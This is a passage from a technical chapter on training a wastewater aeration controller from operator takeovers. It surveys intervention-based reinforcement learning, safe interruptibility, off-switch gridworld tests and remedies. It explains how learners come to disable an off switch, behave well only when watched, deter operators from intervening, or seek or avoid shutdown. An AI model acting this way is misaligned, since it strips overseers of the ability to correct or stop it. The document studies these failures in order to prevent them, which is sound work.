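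The second experiment used a sluggish PID controller that often failed to reach the setpoint. The inferred weights on closeness to the setpoint were negative (−0.26 and −0.18), so the learned reward penalised the policy for staying close to it. This happened because the method assumes that the demonstrations are nearly optimal and finds a reward under which they are. Operators who always retreat to 3.0 mg/L would cause the same kind of error, and the method might infer a reward for heavy aeration. In the reactor, 24 minutes of further training with the correct objective repaired the damage.

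The engineers could apply a cautious version of that second stage to the tank. They would start from the operators' storm setpoint of 3.0 mg/L and, guided by the plant's own cost, $E_t+wA_t$, lower it by 0.1 mg/L from one mild storm to the next, with a second ammonia probe in service. Operators would sometimes take over again as ammonia began to rise. Those takeovers would be more informative than the original ones because they would happen near the point where the air supply becomes too low.

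## Learning from the fact that the operator stepped in

An operator who enters 3.0 mg/L in every storm is a poor example to copy, but may still be right that the controller's setpoint was too low. So the controller can learn from the takeover itself, by treating it as a penalty on the controller's preceding actions. The operator then has to recognise a bad situation but doesn't need to know the best response.

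### The takeover as a penalty

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this on three Atari games. A person watched a program learn to play and blocked any move that would cause a catastrophe as the researchers defined it, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The person substituted a safe move, and the program received a penalty for the one it had proposed. After 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and cut deaths in Road Runner by a factor of 50.

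The penalty did not work well alone. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty well above the highest total score the program could earn, so that no score could make up for a catastrophe. The program kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because it gradually forgot the penalty and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. A plant controller that keeps learning could have the same problem once takeovers become rare, unless old takeovers stay in its training data.

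Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, made the penalty the entire objective. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives each step the reward

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the operator takes over at the next step}\\ \phantom{-}0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and looks for the policy with the highest expected total. The operator's own moves stay in the data, but nothing tells the policy to copy them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A clone of the driver learns to brake hard, whereas a policy trained on the penalty learns to avoid situations that call for it.

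The method also handles the steps before a takeover better than most kinds of imitation. In the earlier example of eight low setpoints before a storm takeover, only the last one receives the −1, but the value estimates propagate the penalty to the earlier ones. If the first low setpoint always led to this takeover, its value estimate would include $0.99^7$, or 93%, of the penalty with $\gamma=0.99$.

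### How good a judge the operator has to be

Luo and colleagues gave their simulated operators two separate abilities. One policy chose the operator's moves during a takeover, and a score $Q^{\text{ref}}$, where higher is better, determined when the takeover happened. The operator stepped in with a probability of about 95% if

$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^H)>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^C)+\delta$$

and about 5% otherwise. The tolerance $\delta$ is how much worse the controller's action has to be than the operator's before the operator objects.

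They compared RLIF with methods including HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections, on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The table shows the results with the least skilled operators. Pen scores are success rates in per cent, and in the other tasks a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
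|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The walker's operators controlled it poorly but were excellent at judging when to step in, because their $Q^{\text{ref}}$ came from a strong policy. With equally poor control but mediocre judgment, the score fell from 103 to 67, and with poor judgment to 34. So RLIF tolerates an operator who responds badly, but not one who often steps in at the wrong time.

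Each learner also started with 10 to 50 recorded runs by an expert. These runs probably account for much of the hopper's score of 75 when takeovers were random and contained no information about the task. In a further test, a person supervised a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

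Real people may not judge individual actions in the way the formula assumes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best available one, when people stepped in as when they left it alone. But people tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. Progress was measured as $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, the change over the last $k$ steps in how promising the robot's situation was. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with simulated operators who followed this rule as with real people.

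If operators at the tank behave this way, the last setpoint before a takeover may be no worse than the ten before it. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the penalty over several earlier steps for this kind of reason. If the takeover follows step $t$, the reward $i$ steps earlier becomes

$$\tilde r_{t-i}=r_{t-i}-\lambda\rho^i,\qquad i=0,\dots,I-1$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, $\rho$ makes it fade for earlier steps, and $I$ is how many steps it covers. They trained a real robot arm on five tasks by combining this penalty with a reward for finishing the task and direct imitation of the person's corrections. Imitation was critical to performance, while the penalty made training substantially faster.

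### Why many poor policies avoid takeovers

If takeovers are the only thing that counts, a controller that never draws one has a perfect score. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how little that can mean. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

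If $\phi(s,a)$ is the chance that the operator intervenes when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's overall intervention rate is

$$\mathcal I(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

This is linear in $d$. Suppose one policy spends 6% of its steps holding a low oxygen setpoint under a rising load, and operators intervene in half of those steps, so its intervention rate is 0.03. If a second policy never does this and draws no interventions, a policy whose visit frequencies are the average of the two has a rate of 0.015.

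The values of $d$ that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners, usually in many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face. Pronovost and colleagues call this set of minimum points $\mathcal D_{\min}$ the minimal-intervention face. A learner that only counts takeovers cannot choose between policies whose $d$ lies on this face.

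How informative the interventions are depends on how much those policies differ in what actually matters. With $r^*$ for the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, the measure is

$$\sup_{d,d'\in\mathcal D_{\min}}\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a)$$

or the gap between the best and worst policies on the face. A small gap means that avoiding interventions is enough to do the task well. If the operator objects to every departure from the best policy, the face shrinks to a single point and the gap is zero. If the operator objects to only one bad action in one state, almost every policy that avoids it remains.

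Suppose the tank's operators take over whenever ammonia passes 3 mg/L and at no other time. Every policy that keeps ammonia below 3 mg/L then avoids takeovers equally well, including one that holds oxygen at the maximum all year. Using that policy instead of the cheapest one would forgo most of the electricity savings expected from the learned controller.

Luo and colleagues have a guarantee that seems to exclude such cases. They prove that RLIF's policy falls short of the best possible one by no more than

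$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^H\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V^*$, $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^H$ are the values of the best policy, the policy the operator judges by and the operator's own way of running things, and $\epsilon$ measures how often RLIF's policy differs from the last two. The proof assumes that the operator judges the controller's action in every state. An operator who reacts only to high ammonia doesn't do that. Even an operator who does can let a lot through, because with $\gamma=0.99$ the bound allows up to 100 times the tolerance $\delta$. Each quarter-hour of slightly too much air is too small a loss to object to, but the losses add up.

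### Using the earlier policy to choose

A plant rarely starts from nothing. It usually has an earlier policy $\pi_0$, cloned from operators or trained offline, that contains some useful information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues use it to choose among the policies that avoid interventions. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

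The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the new policy's choices are from the earlier policy's. The weight $\omega$ is small, typically 0.001 or 0.01, so avoiding interventions takes priority, and closeness to the earlier policy decides between options that avoid them equally well. In their analysis, RLIF instead favours variety among those options, because its learning algorithm rewards randomness in the choice of actions.

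A one-step example shows the difference between RIFT and RLIF. Suppose that, under a rising load, the tank's earlier policy chooses 0.8 mg/L in 50% of cases, 1.4 in 35%, 2.0 in 10% and 3.0 in 5%. Operators always take over at 0.8 and never at the other three. With a very small $\omega$, RIFT drops 0.8 and keeps the others in their old proportions, so it chooses them in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases and averages 1.68 mg/L. RLIF chooses the three equally often and averages 2.13 mg/L.

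Pronovost and colleagues compared RLIF and RIFT on a simulated lunar lander. In one test, a simulated supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid being stopped, but RLIF did so by staying off the ground, while RIFT landed. In another test, the supervisor also stopped descents as fast as the expert's. RIFT then learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

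They also delayed the stops or made them unreliable, this time with a supervisor who compared the quality of actions. The table shows how often each method landed successfully.

| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or noise | 62–66% | 99% |
| Stop comes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stop comes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 60% chance of a needless stop in each attempt | 56% | 95% |
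| 99% chance of a needless stop in each attempt | 59% | 61% |
| Supervisor misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |

The RLIF figures are rough, with margins of error of up to 27 percentage points. Needless stops hurt RIFT more than missed ones because they end the attempt and hide what would have happened next, while a missed stop only makes the average penalty smaller.

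The human in all these tests was simulated, either by a policy trained to do the task well or by a fixed rule about the lander's motion. Real supervisors who step in when progress stalls would probably also step in when the lander hovers, so RLIF might learn more from them than from the fixed rule. That wouldn't help much at the tank, because over-aeration doesn't look like a lack of progress. The comparison also put RLIF at a disadvantage because the supervisor only stopped the lander, while Luo and colleagues' version also learns from what happens while the operator is in control.

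RIFT depends on the quality of the earlier policy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT reduces interventions unless the earlier policy already drew as few as possible, but the proof doesn't cover how well the new policy does the task. When they started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly changed its success rate. If the tank's earlier policy is a clone that chooses 3.0 mg/L in every storm and draws no takeovers, the objective is already at its maximum and RIFT will leave the policy as it is. Training also took 2.5 million steps. The tank would need 71 years to make that many decisions, so engineers would have to use a simulator and model the operators in it.

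### Takeovers as preferences

A takeover can also be read as a comparison. At that moment, the operator preferred one action to another. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both the person's action $a^H$ and the action $a^C$ that the policy had proposed in the same state. Training then moves the policy's present choice $\tilde a$ towards the first and away from the second by minimising

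$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert\tilde a-a^H\rVert-\lVert\tilde a-a^C\rVert\big)$$

alongside an ordinary reward for completing the task. The gate $\beta(s)$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the preference counts in each state. For states with takeovers, its target is $\sigma\big(Q(s,a^H)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $Q$ is the learner's estimate of how well an action serves the task. If the person's action scores 2 points higher than the policy's present choice, the target is 0.88. If the policy has since improved and its choice scores 2 points higher, the target is 0.12, so the old correction loses most of its influence. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards zero.

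Mo and colleagues used OHP-RL to train a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. The arm then succeeded without human help in 100%, 70% and 68% of trials, compared with best results of 100%, 46% and 66% among five other methods. In a further sandbag test, the person steered the arm away from danger but didn't guide it towards the goal, much like an operator who retreats to 3.0 mg/L. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while a method that imitates corrections fell from 66% to 30%.

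Without the task reward in the policy's training, success on the bell task dropped from 100% to 34%. To see why the reward matters, suppose the tank's operator replaces a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L with 2.6. For a single setpoint, the preference term falls steadily as the policy's choice rises from 1.0 to 2.6, then stays constant from 2.6 to 3.0. The plant's own cost, $E_t+wA_t$, would therefore have to keep the controller from going above 2.6.

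### How large the penalty should be

Engineers who add a takeover penalty to the plant's cost have to decide how large to make it. Take an invented hour of rising load in which the controller can run lean or cautiously. Lean running costs 10 and draws a takeover 30% of the time. Cautious running costs 13 and draws none. Suppose also that an operator who takes over runs the tank at the same cost as the controller, so the takeover itself costs the plant nothing. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per takeover, the controller compares

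$$\underbrace{10+0.3\lambda}_{\text{lean}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\underbrace{13}_{\text{cautious}}$$

The penalized costs of lean and cautious running are equal at $\lambda=3/0.3=10$. With any larger penalty, the controller over-aerates, and the plant pays 3 more every such hour to prevent takeovers that cost it nothing. At $\lambda=20$, lean running appears to cost 16, so switching to cautious running appears to save 3 in training but raises the real bill by 3.

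In general, the threshold is the extra cost of cautious running divided by the reduction in the chance of a takeover. RLIF has no cost term, so a controller trained with it would run cautiously however much that cost. Saunders and colleagues deliberately set their penalty above any possible gain, which makes sense for actions that are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Most takeovers of the tank's controller don't involve such actions. In the earlier dry-weather example, about two-thirds happened when the controller was sound.

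The penalty should therefore cover only the harm that the cost function leaves out. If a takeover uses operator time worth 2, the full cost of lean running is 10.6, and it is still the better choice. If lean running also risks a permit breach that operators might not prevent, engineers should add the expected cost of the breach to the cost function rather than raise the takeover penalty, which would also penalize the controller for harmless takeovers.

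The effect of a needless takeover depends on whether the controller's move prompted it. If a technician takes over to clean the probe in 5% of hours, and is equally likely to do so under either option, this adds $0.05\lambda$ to both and the threshold stays at 10. But operators who take over because a correct move surprised them penalise that move in particular, and the controller learns to avoid it.

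The threshold also depends on who is on shift. If the day operator takes over in 60% of lean hours and the night operator in 10%, the threshold is 5 by day and 30 at night. Because the time of day is one of the controller's inputs, a penalty of 8 would make it run cautiously by day and lean at night under the same load.

Spreading the penalty over earlier steps can make the total larger than it looks. If a takeover comes at the end of the hour, and the penalty is 4 for the last quarter-hour and 20% smaller for each earlier one, the total is 11.8, which is over the threshold of 10. Iavorskaia and colleagues guard against this by scaling the penalty to the task reward and applying it only before the first few takeovers in each attempt. At the tank, engineers could compare the total penalty with the threshold before training starts. Keeping the total below 10 removes the penalty's incentive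 to over-aerate in this example, although a controller can learn to avoid takeovers even without a penalty.

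## When a controller learns to avoid being taken over

Operators may take over less often because the controller has stopped making the mistakes they were reacting to, or because it has learned to remove their reason or their chance to step in. At the tank, takeovers would fall if the controller started raising the oxygen setpoint before the morning peak, which would correct a fault. They would also fall if it held 3.0 mg/L all year, which would remove the operators' reason to act but be very expensive, or if it kept oxygen low except when operators made their rounds, which would remove their chance to act but do little to reduce ammonia.

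A controller can learn this without the explicit takeover penalties of the previous section. Take the same invented hour of rising load, in which cautious running costs 13 and draws no takeovers, while lean running costs 10 but draws one 30% of the time. Suppose now that operators hold 3.0 mg/L when they take over, and that the hour then costs 22. Lean running averages

$$0.7\times10+0.3\times22=13.6$$

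A controller that learns from these averages will run cautiously, although its cost function never mentions takeovers.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why the operators stepped in. If lean running risked a permit breach that the cost function underweights, cautious running corrects a fault. But if they were reacting to a harmless dip in the oxygen trend, an hour of operation now costs 13 when it could cost 10. Because the takeovers have stopped, nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

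### How well the argument fits a plant

The worry that a controller will learn to avoid takeovers instead of removing faults rests on four premises.

1. Takeovers make the controller's measured results worse.
2. The learning rule carries that loss back to earlier choices.
3. The controller can change the chance of a takeover without fixing anything.
4. Operators sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, or fail to when something is.

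Takeovers worsen the results when operators fall back to 3.0 mg/L in mild weather, but they can improve them in a severe storm. If an hour of the storm costs 90 under the controller and 50 under an operator, a takeover improves the measured result, so the same learning teaches the controller to cause takeovers. The tank's controller can only send setpoints, so it would do this by letting the ammonia rise until an operator takes over.

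The loss from a takeover can affect a controller's earlier choices only if the training data contain takeovers and the controller looks far enough ahead. The digester policy of Yunus and colleagues optimises each day separately, so a takeover tomorrow can't affect today's feed. A policy trained in a simulator without operators never encounters a takeover. Learning on the live tank would also be slow. Lean hours cost either 10 or 22, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so it takes roughly 340 of them to tell an average of 13.6 from 13 with reasonable confidence. If the load rises like this once a day, collecting them would take most of a year. A simulator with modelled operators would remove this delay.

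A controller can't disable a switch in the basic control system, which is out of its reach, but its setpoints affect what operators see and can affect what they dare to do. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when the car behind is too close. The car behind therefore learns to follow closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it, even on snow. A plant controller that also managed a stormwater basin could have a similar effect by keeping the basin nearly full. Operators would then have little reason to take over, because they would have nowhere to send the flow.

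The premise about imperfect operators is the hardest to dispute. If operators took over exactly when the controller was at fault, the controller could reduce takeovers only by removing faults. In the earlier dry-weather example, about two-thirds of takeovers were false alarms, so the controller could also reduce takeovers by being unnecessarily cautious. Operators also missed a fifth of the faults, which weakens the incentive to remove those faults.

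Engineers have the most control over the second premise, because it depends on the learning rule they choose.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Because these interruptions become part of the task the robot is learning, it has more incentive to stay in and sort, although its owners still want the boxes fetched.

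Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. A rule $I(s)$ gives the chance that an interruption is called for in state $s$, and an interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ chooses the actions while it lasts. The policy that actually runs is

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's own policy and $\theta_t$ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect.

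Let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, interruptions included. Let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be the reward that $\pi$ would earn from then on if nobody interrupted again, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the same assumption. The learner is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{INT}$, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\big]=0$$

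with probability one. So however often people have interrupted it, the learner ends up acting as if they never would again.

Maximizing reward with the interruptions included does not satisfy this definition, as Orseau and Armstrong prove with a two-state example. Entering the state where interruptions occur would be worth 2 if nobody interrupted. With interruptions at least half the time, entering is worth at most 1.75 and staying away is worth 1.8, so the policy that maximizes reward stays away.

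The definition is awkward for a plant because some requested interruptions don't happen while $\theta_t$ is below 1. This lets the learner try its own actions in states where people would otherwise always step in. One of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is $\theta_t=1-c'/\log t$, with $c'$ between 0 and 1. With $c'=1$ and quarter-hour steps, the tank's controller would still keep control in about one in ten of the steps where an interruption is requested after a year, and one in fifteen after a century. A smaller $c'$ reduces the share but never to zero. A takeover switch that sometimes does nothing is not tolerable, but asking operators to leave the controller on for a random share of low-risk hours, as proposed earlier, is a tolerable version of the same idea.

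### Why Q-learning ignores takeovers and Sarsa may not

Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa differ in one term. Both move the estimate for the last action towards a target, which in cost form is

$$\text{Q-learning: }\;c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\quad\text{Sarsa: }\;c+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

Here $a_{t+1}$ is the next action the plant receives, whether the controller or an operator chose it. Q-learning estimates what would follow if the controller's best action were always carried out, while Sarsa estimates what follows when operators run the plant some of the time.

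Suppose the lean choice leads to a state with rising ammonia, where the controller's setpoint costs 10 for the rest of the hour and the operator's 3.0 mg/L costs 22. Q-learning uses the smaller figure, 10, which is below the 13 for the cautious choice, so it stays lean. From the takeovers it learns only that 3.0 mg/L has a high cost in that state. Sarsa's target uses 22 in 30% of cases, so its estimate settles at 13.6 and it switches to the cautious choice. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by replacing $a_{t+1}$ in Sarsa's target with an action drawn from the learner's own policy, which brings the estimate back to 10.

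Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalize this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, assumes that the plant receives whatever action the policy chooses. In their modified-action version, each action is executed with probability $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which can depend on the whole policy $\pi$ as well as the state $s$. For takeovers, $P_A$ is the same mixture of two policies as in Orseau and Armstrong's formula, but it can also describe a clamp, a worn actuator or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run.

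Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can avoid having its actions changed. It can steer the plant away from states where this happens, or it can adjust its present action, or the policy itself, to avoid triggering a change now. They call Sarsa "empirical" when it uses the next action actually executed and "virtual" when it draws one from the policy. They also analyse evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those with the highest total rewards.

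| Method | Steers away from states with takeovers | Adjusts its present action or policy to prevent one | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Lean |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Lean |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Cautious |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Cautious |

Empirical Sarsa may also never converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which no policy satisfies the algorithm's equations, because the executed action changes abruptly when the policy's probability of choosing one action reaches 1.

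### The off-switch tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this behaviour. A simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing a point at every step. Its route passes through a cell where an interruption holds it until the attempt ends half the time. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruptions, but reaching it takes a detour. The robot scores highest on average by pressing the button, but the desired behaviour is to ignore it.

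Two deep-learning systems trained for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored it, but only after the code was changed so that when an interruption replaced Rainbow's action, the training record contained the executed action rather than the one Rainbow had proposed.

In the tank example, Q-learning also becomes cautious if the log pairs the controller's proposed 1.0 mg/L with the cost of 22 that resulted from the operator's 3.0. The 1.0 setpoint then appears to cost 10 in 70% of cases and 22 in the rest, so its estimated cost becomes 13.6.

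Langlois and Everitt ran four methods on a slightly altered version of the grid. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether a method learns about its current policy or about the best one. But Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy and still left the switch alone, so the deciding factor is which next action is used in the update target. Late in training, some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt put down to a fixed learning rate.

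### Conditions that no plant meets

The proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assume that the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and action, and that it visits every entry infinitely often. The tank's state has six measurements. With ten levels for each and 23 possible setpoints, the table has 23 million entries, and at 96 decisions a day, visiting each once would take at least 656 years. Orseau and Armstrong's proof also requires that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover mistakes the plant can't recover from.

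A real controller would replace the table with a neural network, which estimates rarely visited entries from those visited more often. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push it into, and leave that case to future work. Rainbow's result on the grid is encouraging, but the grid is tiny and fully observable. In a plant, operators also act on phone calls and other unrecorded information, so even Q-learning can misjudge their setpoints.

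Common refinements can also make a controller sensitive to takeovers again. Many algorithms learn faster by adding up several recorded costs before they apply the minimum, but if an operator was in control during those steps, the costs result from the operator's actions. Leike and colleagues turned this off in Rainbow because, in another of their tests, adding up three steps was enough to make the algorithm respond to changes in its own future actions. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, could easily be made safely interruptible.

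Deep-learning tests from 2026 mostly examine how systems respond to interruptions, rather than whether they learn to avoid them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) runs simulated flights of uncrewed aircraft in matched pairs, so that any difference within a pair comes from the interruption. Some interruptions start at a fixed step and last 10 or 20 steps. Others start when another aircraft comes within 2 metres and end once all other aircraft are more than 3 metres away. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) changes the request given to web-browsing agents halfway through a task and counts how many complete the new request within a given number of actions. Most of the adaptation happens within about ten actions.

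Both designs measure recovery after an interruption well. Avoidance would show up earlier, in the choices a controller makes after long training with interruptions. Matched pairs could also test for avoidance. Engineers could train two copies of a controller on the same simulated storms, with modelled operators taking over from only one of them, and then run both copies through new storms with nobody intervening. If the copy trained with takeovers uses more air, or runs lean at different times, the takeovers have changed its policy. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a process controller.

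### Scoring a takeover as the end of a run

Reinforcement learning software often divides data into episodes, and a takeover is a convenient place to end one. The software usually assigns a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent facing shutdown can therefore score higher by either preventing the shutdown or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero.

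For the tank, the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the score. The controller's average cost was 15 an hour, or 3.75 per quarter-hour step, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the expected future cost is 100 times that, or 375. The engineers could use the negative of the cost as the score. They could also add 10 points to every step so that most scores are positive, which doesn't change the ranking of policies if the run never ends.

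| Score per step | Expected future score if the controller stays on | Score after a takeover | What the controller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −cost | −375 | 0 | To seek takeovers |
| 10 − cost | +625 | 0 | To shun takeovers |
| 3.75 − cost | 0 on average | 0 | To seek them before storms and shun them in dry weather |

The solution in the last row works only on average. At the start of an eight-hour storm that lowers the score by 60 an hour, the expected future score is about 300 below average, so ending the run there looks like a large gain.

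The remedy is to treat the takeover as a gap in the recording, not as the end of the task. The last automatic step then keeps its normal Q-learning target, with the state at takeover as $s'$. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* describes the general idea of updating after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected.

### The case against indifference

A controller that does not account for takeovers can make plans that it will never complete. Suppose the tank's controller plans to let ammonia build up to 3.5 mg/L in the evening, when electricity is expensive, and clear it after midnight, when electricity is cheaper. The operators always take over at 3.0 mg/L and aerate heavily, so the plant has high ammonia and still pays the evening price to clear it.

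If operators take over with probability $p$, lean running actually costs $10+12p$. Cautious running costs 13, so it is cheaper when $p$ is above 0.25, but Q-learning chooses lean running whatever $p$ is. If operators take over 90% of the time, lean running costs 20.8, and the operators would probably switch the controller off for good.

Langlois and Everitt accept that indifferent learners earn less, but argue that they may be preferable when the objective contains a mistake, because repeated interruptions make the mistake obvious. Some methods that respond to supervision can instead learn to behave well only where a supervisor is checking. This is a good argument for a new controller whose cost function nobody fully trusts, but a weaker one for a controller that has run for years, where the operators' habits may be more likely to be the problem.

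A controller that is indifferent to overrides also ignores changes that it should take into account. In another test by Leike and colleagues, a simulated robot on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points can drink whisky for 5 points. Drinking makes it move at random most of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. Learners based on Q-learning drink the whisky because they estimate future points as if their later moves will go as chosen. Langlois and Everitt ran their four methods on a smaller version of the test. Two methods left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, and the other two avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

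An aeration controller's own actions can also cause its later setpoints to be overridden. Suppose the blowers overheat after several hours at full power, and their protection then caps the oxygen level at 2.0 mg/L. A controller that plans as if every future setpoint will be applied will run the blowers at full power early in a storm, and the cap will then limit it during the peak.

Planned interruptions raise a similar problem. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent that knows about an interruption in advance should prepare for it, and that this may need a completely different solution. For example, the controller should bring the tank to a comfortable level before a technician takes the ammonia probe out for cleaning. A controller that ignores takeovers has no reason to do this.

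### Remedies

Engineers can resolve much of this conflict by choosing which action to log. If the training record contains the executed action, Q-learning is unaffected by whatever changed it. If the record contains the requested action, the change becomes part of how the plant responds, and the controller learns to plan for it. Engineers can therefore log the operator's setpoint during an unplanned takeover and the controller's own request when the blowers can't deliver it. They can also add the timetable for planned probe cleaning to the state. Langlois and Everitt point out that a change can be treated as part of the plant only if it depends solely on the state and the controller's choice there. Takeovers that happen because operators have come to distrust the whole policy don't meet that condition.

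Deleting the manual steps from the training data is a cruder way to make a controller indifferent to takeovers. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that this can work for several learners that don't observe each other's actions, if every learner gets a signal when any of them is interrupted. That matters when tanks share blowers, because a takeover at one tank changes the air available to the others. But engineers must delete only the steps in which an operator acted. If they also delete the automatic step that led to the takeover, the controller can't learn from the data that running lean leads to high ammonia. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn against this kind of deletion, because removing every transition into a state makes the state look unreachable.

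An indifferent controller learns nothing about its faults from takeovers, so engineers need to supply that information separately. They can review takeovers, along with a sample of hours without takeovers, and add a cost wherever a laboratory sample or a second probe confirms harm. Suppose the review finds that 5% of lean hours caused harm worth 80. Lean running then costs $10+0.05\times80=14$, and the controller becomes cautious because of the harm, not because operators stepped in. If the review finds no harm, the controller stays lean and the engineers can discuss the takeovers with the operators. The fault labels must come from evidence about the plant, because labeling every takeover a fault would amount to penalizing takeovers.

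Engineers can also limit what the controller can influence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends override mechanisms that work outside an agent's reasoning loop and that the agent can't tamper with. A switch in the basic control system meets that requirement, but the controller can still affect the operator's reasons for using it. Removing inputs such as the shift rota makes it harder for a policy to depend on who is watching, but the time of day would reveal much the same thing, and the controller needs it to anticipate the load.

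Shortening a controller's planning horizon reduces its incentive to avoid being taken over. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a condition under which an agent with a long enough planning horizon does best by influencing the standard it is judged by. At the tank, the controller could do this by getting operators used to higher ammonia. *MONA* (2025) proposes that a learner optimise only one step at a time and receive an additional score for how good its approver expects each action to be in the long run. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state, whereas a learner trained this way has an incentive to control only the current step.

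For aeration, that long-run score would have to come from engineers or a process model, since a setpoint can affect the ammonia for hours. If engineers score setpoints by their predicted effect on ammonia and electricity, the controller can still prepare for the morning peak without being rewarded for avoiding a takeover. But if the scores come from operators who like to see plenty of oxygen, the controller will still learn to over-aerate.

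## Inferring goals and unstated limits from setpoint changes and clamps

Operators can also change what a controller does without taking over from it. Someone who wants more air in the tank can leave the learned controller on and raise its minimum allowed oxygen setpoint from 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L. The log then records which variable the operator cared about and a level they found acceptable, which is more than a takeover usually provides, but it doesn't record the reason. Engineers who want the controller to learn from the clamp have to work out whether the operator was expressing a goal, enforcing an unwritten limit, or doing neither.

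### How a clamp steers a controller

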